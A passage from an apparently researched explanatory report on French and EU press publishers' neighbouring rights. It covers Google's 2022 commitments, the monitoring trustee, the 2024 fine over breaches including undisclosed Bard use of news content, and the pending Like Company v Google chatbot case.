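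Google must make its offer by 5 December, three months after the request. The negotiating period ends the same day, so Google could meet the deadline with an offer that afternoon and leave the newspaper no time to discuss it. The first offer allowed the two sides to extend the period by agreement. Throughout these months, Google must keep displaying the newspaper's extracts and photographs as before, so the publisher does not lose readers by holding out.

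If Google and the publisher have not agreed, either side can ask an arbitral tribunal to set the payment, using the criteria in Article L.218-4. Google pays the arbitrators' fees in full if the publisher requests it, including on appeal. The first offer stated that the publisher would pay its own lawyers.

Under that offer, either side had two months after the talks to start an arbitration in Paris, in French, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Each side would name one arbitrator, and those two would choose a president. All three needed at least ten years' experience of licensing intellectual property and copyright. They had six months to decide, after which the loser could take the whole case, on the facts as well as the law, to a second tribunal. On that timetable, the newspaper in the example could have waited until the summer of 2023 for a first award.

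Google proposed private arbitration rather than the public authority that Duby-Muller and Garcia had recommended, and both the proceedings and the award would be confidential. Its draft confidentiality agreement also covered the negotiations. Newspapers could not have shown each other their offers, and an arbitrator's reasoning on indirect revenue would have helped only the publisher in that arbitration. This secrecy makes it hard for publishers to check Google's promise of non-discriminatory criteria, which is much of the reason the trustee is important.

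### The figures Google has to supply

An annex to the commitments lists the basic data. Google's first version, in December 2021, had nine items. It covered indirect search revenue in one vague line, describing it as advertising income that might result from the attraction of press content, and gave no method for calculating it.

Google's *Annexe 1* (2024), updated on 5 July 2024, has sixteen items. Google must report how often it showed a publisher's content in Search, News and Discover, and how often users clicked on it. It must give these figures month by month and compare the publisher's share with that of the French online press as a whole. Google also reports the advertising revenue associated with protected content on Search and Discover, both for the publisher concerned and for all publishers together. Other items cover the commission Google earns on advertisements on the publisher's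 own site, including the part that comes from readers sent there by Google's search engine.

The annex now requires Google to count, as indirect revenue, the advertising income from up to six searches after one in which it displayed protected content, provided they belong to the same visit. If a reader looks up the election results, sees no advertisement, and clicks on a sponsored hotel link three searches later, Google counts the income from that click, but it doesn't count income from the reader coming back the next morning to book the hotel. The rule also leaves out the value of what Google learns about the reader during the visit, although a separate item requires Google to describe the data it collects and how it uses them.

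The six-search limit is arbitrary, as any limit would be, but a number that both sides can argue about is better than the unexplained offers of 2020. The annex only requires Google to disclose this revenue. The parties still have to negotiate how much of it should go into the offer and what percentage the publisher should receive.

Google and the trustee review the list every year. Google's *Annexe 1* (2026), in force since 31 March 2026, has 22 items. The additions include the share of all searches in France that display at least one piece of protected content, with separate figures for the general, news, image and video tabs. Google argued in 2020 that news accounted for at most 3% of searches. The new figure is useful to publishers because it also counts searches that aren't for news but display a newspaper article, such as a search for a recipe or a football club.

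Two items on the 2024 list no longer appear: an estimate of what protected content was worth on Google News, which carries no advertising, and the number of accredited journalists at each agency. Both lists name only Search, News and Discover as display services, although Google (2024) had told the Autorité that it would extend its data and calculations to other services that might show protected content.

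Only the trustee and its experts see the most sensitive figures, such as Google's revenue in France from search and display advertising. A newspaper can study the income Google attributes to its articles, but it relies on the trustee to judge whether that amount is reasonable given the total.

### The monitoring trustee

The Autorité had not used a trustee in 2020, and the breaches that followed were a good reason to use one this time. Google's commitments also covered its behaviour over several years, which is harder to verify than a single act such as selling a subsidiary. The Autorité's president approved the consulting firm Accuracy as trustee. Its contract dates from 7 October 2022, about ten weeks after the commitments took effect.

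Accuracy supervises the negotiations and meets Google at least once a month, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. It reports to the Autorité every quarter and must do so at once if it believes Google is breaking a commitment. It can hire technical, financial and intellectual property experts, and appoint an auditor to certify Google's financial figures.

The trustee also settles certain disputes during the talks. It can give an opinion on whether a company counts as a publisher or agency, whether a website contains protected content, and whether a request for further data is relevant and feasible. Google has promised to follow these opinions, but publishers can disregard them and go to court. This difference favours the publishers, who have less information than Google.

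The trustee has no power over the price, which the arbitrators set, and cannot impose penalties. Only the Autorité can decide that Google has broken a commitment. In an earlier case, the Paris Court of Appeal held that a trustee's reports may inform such a decision but do not bind the Autorité.

Google pays the trustee, as is usual in such arrangements. The commitments require that the fee not compromise the trustee's independence, and Google's first offer barred the trustee from working for Google in any other capacity during its term and for a year afterwards. These safeguards address conflicts of interest, but they help less if Google is slow to answer the trustee's questions, since the trustee needs documents that Google holds to supervise it. Google promised to cooperate fully, but the Autorité later found that it had broken this commitment, among others.

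### Term and renewal

The Autorité accepted the commitments for five years and can renew them once for another five if it gives reasons. They became binding on 27 July 2022, when Google received formal notice of the decision. Counted from that date, the first term ends on 27 July 2027, and a renewal would extend the commitments to July 2032. Ferrari (2026), in *French Google case sets example*, reports that a review will take place in 2027.

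If the Autorité does not renew the commitments, publishers will keep their rights under the 2019 law, including the right to data, but will lose the deadlines, the trustee, and arbitration at Google's expense.

Nobody appealed the decision, so it became final. As part of the deal, Google dropped its appeal against the €500 million fine, and the Paris Court of Appeal recorded the withdrawal in January 2023.

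### The Alliance's agreement and the publishers that signed

The Alliance reached its own agreement with Google before the Autorité closed the case. The two announced it on 3 March 2022 in *L'Alliance de la Presse d'Information Générale (APIG) et Google* (2022), having begun negotiations the previous September, two months after the fine. The agreement covered only payment for the neighbouring right. It set the principles on which Google would negotiate individual licences with the Alliance's members, so each publisher still had to conclude its own contract.

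The two sides also amended their 2021 framework agreement to cover only Showcase, which undid the bundling that the Autorité had condemned. Under the earlier arrangement, Google had agreed to pay 121 publishers $76 million over three years to end the dispute, according to documents seen by Reuters and cited in Arab News' *Google resolves French fight over payment to publishers*. That averages about $209,000 a year per publisher. The 2022 announcement gave no total, but Google's head in France, Sébastien Missoffe, said that payments to the Alliance's 300 titles would begin within weeks.

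The Alliance's members had a negotiated framework from March, and from July the seventh commitment allowed them to reopen whatever they had agreed under it. They could therefore accept Google's money and still ask for better terms once they had seen the new data.

AFP later put the number of publishers with agreements at 450. That may well be a count of titles rather than companies, like the Alliance's 300, because French press groups often own many newspapers and sites. By 18 August 2023, for example, 38 entities had asked Google to negotiate under the commitments, on behalf of 86 website domains. Google had made offers to 23 of those entities, covering 38 domains.

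## 2023 and 2024: the Bard chatbot and the €250 million fine

On 20 July 2023, just under a year after the commitments became binding, the Autorité opened an inquiry on its own initiative into whether Google was keeping them. Google had launched Bard, its AI chatbot, in France a week earlier. The investigators sent Google their report in October, Google agreed in December not to contest it, and in March 2024 the Autorité fined the company €250 million.

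In *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024), the Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had breached its first, second, fourth and sixth commitments and its promise to cooperate with the trustee. The investigators had also alleged a breach of the third commitment, on displaying content during talks, but the final ruling does not include it. Most of the decision concerns how Google calculated its offers. In the few pages on Bard, the Autorité applied the commitments to an AI service for the first time.

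The French competition authority held that a company that writes its own commitments must be able to keep them from the first day and cannot later argue that they are difficult to carry out. It also held that each commitment binds separately, so keeping most of them is no defence.

### Dealings with the trustee

Accuracy, the monitoring trustee, sent the Autorité four quarterly reports between January and October 2023, and much of the evidence came from them. Google gave Accuracy little information at first. Google cited its internal rules and "safeguards" against unauthorised changes to show that negotiations did not affect the ranking or display of a newspaper's articles. Accuracy could not check the third and fifth commitments properly until the spring of 2023, or the sixth until October.

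The Autorité treated this as a breach in itself. If the trustee cannot verify a commitment because of what Google has or has not supplied, that counts as non-compliance. The rule puts the burden of proof on Google, which holds nearly all the evidence.

In November 2022 Google launched an automated system through which publishers could request talks, receive offers and sign contracts. Accuracy learned of it in passing three weeks later, on a routine monthly call. Google also took 43 days on average to pay invoices that were due on receipt. It refused to give some publishers a report by the trustee's intellectual property experts on what counts as protected content. The report would have been most useful to publishers whose eligibility Google disputed.

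Google also wanted to hear of any suspected breach before the Autorité de la concurrence did. It had some basis for this, since under an annex to the commitments, the trustee, Accuracy, must talk to Google without delay whenever it has doubts. But Google kept making this demand for months after the first critical quarterly report, and once proposed the exact sentence Accuracy should use to express its concerns. The Autorité concluded that Google was trying to gain time to change its behaviour before the investigators learned of a breach.

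### How Google calculated its offers

Google worked out one sum for all eligible French press titles and then divided it. The eligible titles were those certified by the official joint commission for press publications, plus any that Google or the trustee added.

For its search engine, Google took a sample of 1% of French search traffic and looked at the advertising revenue of the results pages that showed press content. It divided each page's revenue equally among the unpaid results on it. In the Autorité's illustration, a page earns €1 and shows ten results, so each result is worth €0.10. If three of them come from press publishers, €0.30 goes into the total. Google then calculated its payment as a percentage of that total.

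Discover carried no advertising in France when Google designed the method, so Google estimated its value from unnamed countries where Discover did carry advertising. Google News has no advertising anywhere, and Google valued it at a fraction of the Discover figure. Google then added a lump sum for indirect revenues, set as a percentage of the other three amounts.

Google divided the result using estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb of how many visits each site received from search engines. Titles with official general news status got a supplement.

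The percentages are confidential, but Google's reasoning on the search rate is public. In an annex to its settlement proposal, Google (2023) argued that a new right has no market price yet and that comparable rights cost between 1% and 10% of revenue. Writers of general literature usually receive 8% to 10%. Private radio stations pay 4% to 7% for recorded music, less a reduction for airtime without music, and nightclubs pay 1.65% before discounts. The radio comparison is fair because Google's method also counts only the part of a page that shows press content. However, Google chose its own rate, whereas an administrative commission set the radio and nightclub rates.

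### A worked example

The figures below are invented, and a single rate of 5% replaces the confidential rates. Suppose Google attributes €80 million a year of search advertising to press content, and another €20 million to Discover and News. A regional daily receives 2% of the traffic that search engines send to the press, and a small history quarterly receives 0.001%.

| Invented figures | No indirect revenue | Indirect revenue at 10% of direct | Indirect revenue equal to direct search revenue |
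|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revenue | €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| Indirect revenue | €0 | €10 million | €80 million |
| Payment to all publishers (5%) | €5 million | €5.5 million | €9 million |
| Regional daily (2%) | €100,000 | €110,000 | €180,000 |
| History quarterly (0.001%) | €50 | €55 | €90 |

The middle column resembles the method that the Autorité criticised, and the last column follows what Google promised in the settlement. The daily's payment is 64% higher in the last column, although Google showed the same articles to the same readers in both cases.

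The quarterly would have received nothing in any of the three cases, because Google did not pay titles whose share was less than €100. Without that threshold, it would have received €90 in the last column.

### Late notes and figures that did not match

Google had told the trustee that it would send each publisher an offer together with a note explaining the method. It often sent the note late. The news site Atlantico received it more than three months after the offer, and the publisher of *Le Nouveau Détective* received it more than four months after signing its contract. Humanoid, which publishes the technology sites Numerama and Frandroid, signed without ever seeing it.

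Publishers who did receive the note could not reproduce their offers. Google supplied SimilarWeb's estimate of a publisher's own traffic on request, but not the total for the whole press, so the publisher could not work out its percentage. Three sets of offers implied different totals, although they were based on the same method and the same year.

Google's sample covered 1% of French search traffic but only 0.8% of search revenue, so multiplying by 100 would have produced too low a figure. Google said it adjusted for the gap, but there was no sign that it had told publishers about the gap or the adjustment.

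According to the notes themselves, Google calculated its offer to publishers without using the figures it had to disclose to them under the second commitment.

Accuracy, the trustee, took a milder view than the Autorité. By July 2023 it thought Google's revisions had made the negotiations much more transparent, and it accepted that the criteria were now objective. The Alliance told the investigators that transparency had improved significantly, though it could still see little of what Google earned from French users. *Le Nouveau Détective*'s publisher called the offers "indecipherable". The Autorité was not bound by the trustee's opinion and found that the method breached the first commitment throughout. Its stricter view is more convincing because clearer explanations are of limited use to a publisher that still cannot check the result.

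News agencies received even less information. Google proposed to pay them a share of what it paid publishers, in proportion to the number of journalists they employed. The collecting society DVP objected that this ignored how much material an agency sold. Google's note for agencies was available only in English, and the Autorité could not tell from it whether the starting figure was all or only part of the money paid to publishers.

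### Equal treatment of unequal titles

The Autorité also found that the method treated different titles the same way, which breached the first commitment's requirement of non-discriminatory criteria. SimilarWeb's figures measured a site's audience from search engines, while Article L.218-4 refers to how much the platform uses a publication. Google could therefore pay less to a site whose extracts it displayed constantly than to one whose extracts it displayed rarely, if the second attracted more visits.

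Google also gave every result on a page the same value, regardless of its position. Weighting by position would be more accurate, because users click far more often on the first result. But press articles often appear low on the page, and Google calculated that weighting would greatly reduce the total for search. The Autorité accepted the less accurate method because it paid the press more.

Google defended the €100 threshold by pointing out that the commitments allow an offer of zero. The Autorité de la concurrence replied that they allow it only when a publisher wants to grant a free licence or when the legal criteria justify no payment, so small amounts are still owed. Google also calculated revenue in dollars but set the threshold in euros, so a title close to the limit could lose its payment because the exchange rate changed.

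### Indirect revenues and headlines

The lump sum for indirect revenues came to less than 1% of what Google earned from search advertising in France in 2022. Google said it had no proof of a causal link between such revenues and press content, and that it offered the lump sum only because the 2021 decision required it to.

This position was legally weak. In 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal had written that Google benefited from advertising and, "above all", from the way press content makes its search engine attractive. Google had promised in the commitments to respect that judgment. A method that treats the search engine's attractiveness as a small supplement to advertising is hard to reconcile with the judgment.

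The economic evidence is less conclusive. Google's data showed that visits that included Google News or Discover earned, on average, over 50% more than visits that did not. Visits in which Google displayed protected content also earned more than those without it. The Autorité thought this was consistent with news leading people to search more. Heavy users of Google may also read more news there and click on more advertisements, in which case removing the news would cost Google much less than the gap suggests. The figures do not distinguish between the two explanations, though they make a share close to zero implausible.

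Google also left out every result that consisted of a headline alone, on the principle that headlines are always exempt. Such results made up between 20% and 30% of press content displayed on Google News in September 2022. The Autorité required a case-by-case approach but did not rule that every headline requires payment. It suggested, as an example, counting only headlines above a certain number of characters.

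Google mishandled the yearly update as well. In January 2023 it asked for an extra month, arguing that American stock market rules prevented it from sharing revenue figures before it published its accounts. The Autorité gave it 48 hours after publication. At the time only one publisher, Humanoid, was formally entitled to an update. Most of the contracts Google signed under the commitments either did not mention updates or limited them to search revenue, so the payments for Discover, News and indirect revenues stayed fixed while Google's own estimates of all three were rising.

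### Incomplete data

Google failed to meet the second commitment, on data, in several ways. For publications hosted on part of a larger site, such as Ouest-France's sailing magazine *Voiles et Voiliers*, it did not provide separate figures in time. It left headline-only results out of the reports as well as the payments. When the publisher Scrineo asked for more traffic data, Google sent figures that the Autorité judged neither relevant nor reliable.

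The most important gap concerned the six searches that follow the display of press content. Google had committed to reporting all advertising revenue from them, but reported only the percentage that it considered due to the press. The publishers wanted to dispute that percentage, but they could not calculate the full amount from the figures they received.

Google breached the fourth commitment because none of its offers complied with the first. The fourth commitment requires a compliant offer within three months, and according to Accuracy, Google had made all its offers within that limit. No publisher had yet asked for arbitration.

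### Press content in Bard

Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, answered users' questions in conversational text. *Related rights* (2024), the Autorité de la concurrence's statement on the fine, identifies three stages at which Google used press content for the service.

Google first trained PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard, to learn statistical patterns from a large body of text. It acknowledged that some of this text came from the sites of publishers and news agencies. When the investigators asked whether these were French or foreign, Google did not say.

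For grounding, Bard sent a query to Google's search engine each time someone asked a question and used the results to write its answer. Google explained that language models produce probable combinations of words and do not "know" facts, so a model trained months earlier needs search results to answer a question about today's news.

The last stage was display, when the user saw the finished answer. Google said that a filter, the "recitation checker", removed drafts containing recognisable text from press sites. But the Alliance gave the investigators screenshots of Bard summarising the news and reproducing headlines. In the investigators' own tests, Bard summarised recent events and named French and foreign news organisations as its sources. A chatbot's description of its own sources is poor evidence of how it works, but Google confirmed in writing that Bard relied on search results.

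Google was already collecting press content for PaLM 2 while it negotiated the commitments with the Autorité de la concurrence, but it told neither the Autorité nor the publishers. The Autorité found that by not telling them, Google breached the duty of transparency in the first commitment.

The Autorité's reasoning is brief. The first commitment concerns payment for displaying protected content, and the Autorité left open whether the neighbouring right covers an AI service's use of articles. Google could therefore have argued that it had no duty to disclose a use for which it might owe nothing. The best answer is that publishers cannot claim payment for a use, or argue about whether it is protected, if they don't know about it. Because Google did not contest the finding, the Autorité never had to set out that argument in full.

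### Refusing Bard meant refusing Google

A website can publish a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the automated programs that read the web, which pages they may visit. When Bard arrived in France, publishers could use this file to block Google's crawlers, but doing so also removed their sites from Search, Discover and News. They had no way to keep their articles out of Bard alone. Humanoid told the investigators that it knew of no technical way to opt out of Bard without also leaving the other services.

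A week before Bard's French launch, Google vice-president Romain (2023) acknowledged in *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content* that publishers' existing controls predated the new AI uses.

A publisher that refused to let Bard use its content would have lost readers from Google and ended the display of the content for which it was negotiating payment. The Autorité therefore found a breach of the sixth commitment, which requires Google to keep these negotiations separate from its other dealings with the press. It dated the breach from July 2022, a year before Bard's French launch, but did not explain why.

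In 2019, refusing Google's terms had cost publishers their previews. This time, it would have cost them the link as well.

### Google-Extended

On 28 September 2023 Google introduced a separate control, Google-Extended. *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) presented it as a way for sites to decide whether to help improve Bard and Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses and developers.

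Publishers can add the name Google-Extended to robots.txt to refuse the use of their content for Bard. Google told the investigators that it would then stop using a site's content to train Bard's models or ground its answers, but that it could not remove the site's contribution from a model it had already trained. No crawler is named Google-Extended. Google's ordinary crawlers still visit the site, which remains in the search results.

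The control was not fully effective at first. On 10 October 2023 the investigators asked Bard for the main news on TF1, a television channel whose two sites had opted out. Bard gave a detailed answer, attributed it to those sites and linked to a search page for TF1's news. This suggested that grounding had continued, though the information could have come from other sites that covered TF1's output. The Autorité called the opt-out's effectiveness "still unsatisfactory" at the date of the investigators' report and said it would keep monitoring it.

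A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable (*Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI*) that Google-Extended covered Bard and Vertex AI. Publishers still had to use the ordinary search controls for AI experiments within the search engine, such as Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews, and this limit became more important later. In a later submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, Google again described the tool as covering its Gemini apps and Vertex AI.

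### The settlement and the fine

Google signed the settlement on 22 December 2023. It agreed not to contest the breaches but did not admit guilt. The college set the fine at €250 million, within an agreed range that remains confidential. The breaches lasted nearly fifteen months, from July 2022 to October 2023.

Alphabet's turnover in 2022 was about €268.6 billion, so the legal maximum fine, 10% of turnover, was €26.86 billion. The actual fine was less than 1% of that maximum and equalled about eight hours of sales, compared with thirty hours for the 2021 fine. The Autorité described the breaches as serious and their impact as significant, but did not publish a calculation linking those findings to the amount.

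The settlement also limits the decision's value as a precedent. The Autorité wrote that, because Google did not contest the facts, it would only describe the practices. No court has since examined its reasoning on Bard, headlines or the size of indirect revenues.

Sulina Connal, Google's managing director for news partnerships, wrote in a blog post quoted by TechCrunch that the fine was disproportionate to the issues raised and that Google had settled "because it's time to move on". According to Reuters' *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (2024), the company also complained that it could not predict "which way the wind will blow next" and asked for more clarity on "whom we are paying for what".

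That last request had some merit, because the Autorité had left the status of headlines to a case-by-case assessment and the status of AI uses undecided. But this doesn't excuse Google for sending the notes late or withholding data it had offered to provide. By March 2024, according to the photographers' association UPP, Google had an agreement with the DVP and framework agreements with both the Alliance and the magazine publishers' union, SEPM. The dispute was over how much those agreements paid, and on what basis.

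### What Google promised to change

The corrective measures are in a document that Google sent to the Autorité the day before it signed the settlement. On payment, Google promised to:

- abolish the €100 threshold;
- divide the money according to its own records of how often it displayed each publisher's content, instead of SimilarWeb's estimates;
- set the total for indirect revenues at least as high as the total for direct search revenues;
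- calculate Discover's contribution from its actual French advertising revenue, which now existed.

The new way of dividing the money would apply to publishers that had already signed only when their contracts came up for renewal.

The third promise was worth the most to publishers, as the worked example shows. It is based on the Court of Appeal's words, not a measurement, so it provides a minimum for negotiation but does not settle what indirect revenues are.

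Google conceded less on headlines. It agreed to include headline-only results in the data that publishers receive, but said it would still exclude them from the payment calculation because not all headlines were protected. This fell short of the case-by-case approach the Autorité wanted, under which at least some headlines would count towards payment.

On information, Google agreed to explain each offer individually, to report all the advertising revenue from the six following searches and to ensure that the data and the offer covered the same period. It would appoint a French-speaking contact in Paris for the trustee, pay the trustee's invoices on time and share the experts' report. It also accepted that discussing the trustee's doubts did not entitle it to a grace period before the Autorité learned of them.

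Google promised publishers a written summary of how Bard used press content in training, grounding and display, with an explanation of the opt-out and its limits. The summary would also say that using Google-Extended did not affect a publisher's right to negotiate payment. Google did not offer to pay for these uses, and stated that the summary did not settle whether Bard used protected content.

The Autorité took note of the measures but did not make them part of the commitments. It could therefore fine Google again if the measures proved insufficient, even if Google carried them out.

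There appears to be no public report on whether Google has kept these promises. The trustee reports to the Autorité de la concurrence, and the payment terms are confidential. The Autorité has published updated data lists, but they do not include the formula for the offers, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether Google now values indirect revenues as highly as it said it would.

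## 2024 to 2026: whether an AI answer is a protected use of a press article

When it fined Google €250 million in March 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence wrote that whether the neighbouring right protects press articles used in an AI service "has not yet been settled". It did not have to answer that question to penalise Google for not telling publishers about Bard. Publishers seeking payment need an answer, because Article L.218-4 requires payment only for uses that the right covers.

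The French right comes from an EU directive, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say. By early December 2026, the Court had received its adviser's opinion in a case about Google's chatbot but had not given judgment.

### The case for protection

When a chatbot uses grounding to answer a question about the news, the company running it holds at least a temporary copy of each article the chatbot fetches. Publishers can argue that this copy is already a reproduction, for which Article L.218-2 requires permission.

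That argument isn't enough on its own, because ordinary search engines also copy pages to index them. Publishers have more to gain from basing their case on the answer itself. If it contains sentences from an article, the company has reproduced part of the article a second time and shown it to a reader. Like Company, the Hungarian publisher in the EU case, argued that Gemini's answers went beyond very short extracts and diverted its advertising revenue, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

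Search previews gave readers a reason to click, whereas an AI answer can leave them with nothing more to look up. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, concluded that running a chatbot probably engages both the right of reproduction and the right of making available to the public. The publisher would first have to prove that the answer derived from its article.

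### The case against

The directive's recitals exclude "mere facts" from protection, and a journalist at a rival newspaper may take the facts from an article and write them up afresh. Google can argue that its model does the same. According to heise online's *AI training with protected works becomes a case for the ECJ*, the argument against Like Company's claim is that Gemini merely refers to some of the facts in the protected content.

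The exemptions for links and very short extracts also help Google. In the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and colleagues (2026) argue that paraphrased summaries fall outside Article 15 if they take no more than very short extracts.

The temporary copies may be lawful too. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone to copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of text and data "in order to generate information". Google could argue that this phrase is broad enough to cover grounding.

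Another defence is that an answer based on a free article reaches no "new public", since anyone online could already read the article. EU courts have used this idea to decide when a link to someone else's work needs permission. The idea suits links better than AI answers, because a link takes the reader to the publisher's page and its advertisements.

### One article and three possible answers

An invented example shows where the two cases conflict. A reporter at a regional daily spends two weeks going through the town of Valbrune's accounts and finds that it paid twice for the same repair. The 700-word article is free to read and includes the sentence "For eleven months the town hall paid two firms to mend one bridge, and neither sent a single worker." A user asks a chatbot what happened with the Valbrune bridge, and the chatbot fetches the article.

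Suppose the chatbot replies with that sentence, word for word, and a link. Nineteen words out of 700 look like a very short extract. But in the copyright case *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice held that even eleven words can be a reproduction if they reflect the author's originality, as Verfassungsblog (2025) recalled in a post on the Hungarian case. That ruling helps the owner of the article's copyright. The neighbouring right doesn't depend on originality and has its own exemption for short extracts, so the same nineteen words could infringe the copyright without infringing the neighbouring right. The publisher has a stronger argument under Article L.211-3-1, which denies the exemption to an extract that replaces reading the article, because most people who asked about the bridge would be satisfied with the quoted sentence.

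If the chatbot explains the affair in its own words and takes only "two firms to mend one bridge" from the article, the publisher would probably lose. The reader may well not click, but that is because the facts were enough for them, and the six copied words added little.

A full paraphrase is harder to judge. The chatbot writes 150 words that share no phrase with the article but give the sums, the dates, the names of the firms and the mayor's explanation in the order the reporter chose. This kind of answer harms the newspaper most, because it leaves almost no reason to open the article. Yet the French rule on substitution doesn't obviously apply, because it limits an exemption for extracts and the paraphrase contains none. The publisher would first have to show that the answer reproduces part of the article, which is possible only if the right protects something beyond the exact words, such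 as the reporter's selection and arrangement of details.

If the neighbouring right protects only the wording, an AI company can avoid paying by having its model reword articles more thoroughly, even though the newspaper still loses the same readers.

### *Like Company v Google Ireland*

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including one with free, ad-funded articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google over the use of its articles by Bard, later Gemini, between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. The Budapest regional court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which received them on 3 April 2025 as case C-250/25. The Court of Justice's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the subject as a chatbot's display of text "partially identical" to a press publisher's website.

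Two of the questions concern whether a chatbot's answers can fall under the publisher's rights of reproduction and making available to the public. The others concern whether training a language model on press articles is a reproduction and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining permits it.

The publisher's main example was poor evidence of copying, because so much of Gemini's summary was invented. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the example concerned a July 2023 article about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user named the website and asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a planned pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and said that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned no pool and no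 critics.

The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026. One judge asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that a model might memorise text. They replied that nobody could completely rule this out in a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of Gemini reproducing particular articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, Like Company complained at the hearing about AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as Gemini.

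### The Advocate General's test

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the judges, who are free to reject it. The opinion is mainly about chatbots. Szpunar (2026) treats their retrieval of articles as an "online use" of a press publication, which brings it within the scope of Article 15.

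He does not regard training as an online use. He also found nothing to suggest that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so he advised the Court not to answer the training questions. In case the Court answers them anyway, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

For chatbot answers, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, sets out two factors that decide whether there is a reproduction:

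- whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round a paywall or another effective technical barrier to access or extraction;
- whether the answer only reports the facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

According to Rijo, either is enough for an infringement. The right of making available has a higher threshold because the article's expression must, as a rule, be recognisable "systematically" across the chatbot's answers. A publisher would therefore have to collect many answers to meet it.

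Only the second factor matters for the Valbrune article, which is free to read. The copied sentence is recognisable, but the parties would argue about whether it replaces 700 words. A claim based on the six borrowed words would almost certainly fail. Rijo reports that Szpunar did not accept paraphrase as a defence in itself, so the 150-word answer could infringe if it follows the reporter's account closely enough. The publisher would have a much weaker case if the chatbot had combined reports from four newspapers.

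This reading gives publishers more than Google wanted, but it may also protect them less than the rule for ordinary search results. An extract in a search preview needs permission unless it is very short. Under Szpunar's test, as the press release words it, an AI answer needs permission only if it also makes the original unnecessary. If a chatbot copied two paragraphs of a long investigation and readers still wanted the rest, its operator could argue that it had infringed nothing. That would be a strange result, and the judges may want to address it.

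Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective steps against them. In his view, Google appeared to have taken appropriate steps, and the dolphin summary did not appear to meet the test. Like Company could therefore lose its case in Budapest even if its legal argument succeeds.

### Whether publishers can say no

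Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open on the web implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this, saying that leaving bots unblocked does not prove consent. He reasoned that the bots that collect pages for chatbots are much like those that index pages for search, and that Google uses the same ones for both, so a publisher that blocks them may harm its position in search results.

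But a few points later, he wrote that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Schrepel objects that these two passages are inconsistent. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search engine that sends it most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses access to one newspaper can use another. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that make assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, though five such authorities have examined dealings between Google and the press since 2020.

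Schrepel is right about Google's search engine, and the Autorité's findings of 2020 support him. His objection is weaker against a chatbot company with no search engine, because a newspaper can block that company's crawler and lose few readers. It is also weaker for the Gemini app, which publishers can refuse separately through Google-Extended. Even an effective refusal only keeps a newspaper's articles out of the answers. To be paid, the publisher still needs the company to want its articles more than those of competing publishers.

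Other scholars worry about a ruling that goes too far the other way. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service. It adds that this might leave the problems of creators' consent and revenue distribution unsolved.

Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation, with the November opinion as its latest event.

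### National rules that make platforms pay

Even if the Court decides that the right covers some AI answers, publishers will still have to obtain payment for them. *Meta Platforms Ireland v AGCOM* (C-797/23) concerns how far a member state may help them do so. Under Italian law, the communications regulator AGCOM sets "fair compensation" when a publisher and an online service cannot agree. Meta, which owns Facebook, challenged the system, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice about the nature of the press right, platforms' duties and AGCOM's role.

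According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, Szpunar advised in his 2025 opinion in that case that the right is meant to do more than let publishers refuse unpaid use. The Grand Chamber, the Court's larger panel for important cases, largely followed him on 12 May 2026 and held that EU law does not necessarily rule out the Italian system.

Szpunar returned to the limits on what states may do in an opinion of 19 November 2026 on a similar Belgian law, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He wrote that a state may have an authority supervise negotiations and may require platforms to share the information needed to calculate a payment, provided that publishers keep it confidential. But publishers must remain free to refuse a licence or grant one without payment,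 and both sides must be free to leave the negotiations without a contract. He cited the May judgment on these freedoms.

So a regulator may help set a price for press content, but it may not force a platform to buy it. This limit addresses Google's old complaint about a forced purchase. It also leaves publishers exposed to the threat Google made in 2019, unless competition law stops a dominant company from carrying out such a threat.

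In the Belgian opinion, Szpunar also considers that a platform that reuses an article already online carries out a separate act covered by the publisher's right. If the judges agree, this would help publishers by making the argument that a free article has no "new public" much weaker.

The *Meta* judgment limits what France could do about AI answers, though it does not decide whether they are a protected use. The Court treated Article 15(1) as full harmonisation, so member states cannot give publishers a wider right than the directive does. If the Court rules in *Like Company* that a paraphrase of the facts is free, the French parliament could not require payment for it under the neighbouring right.

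### The French bills

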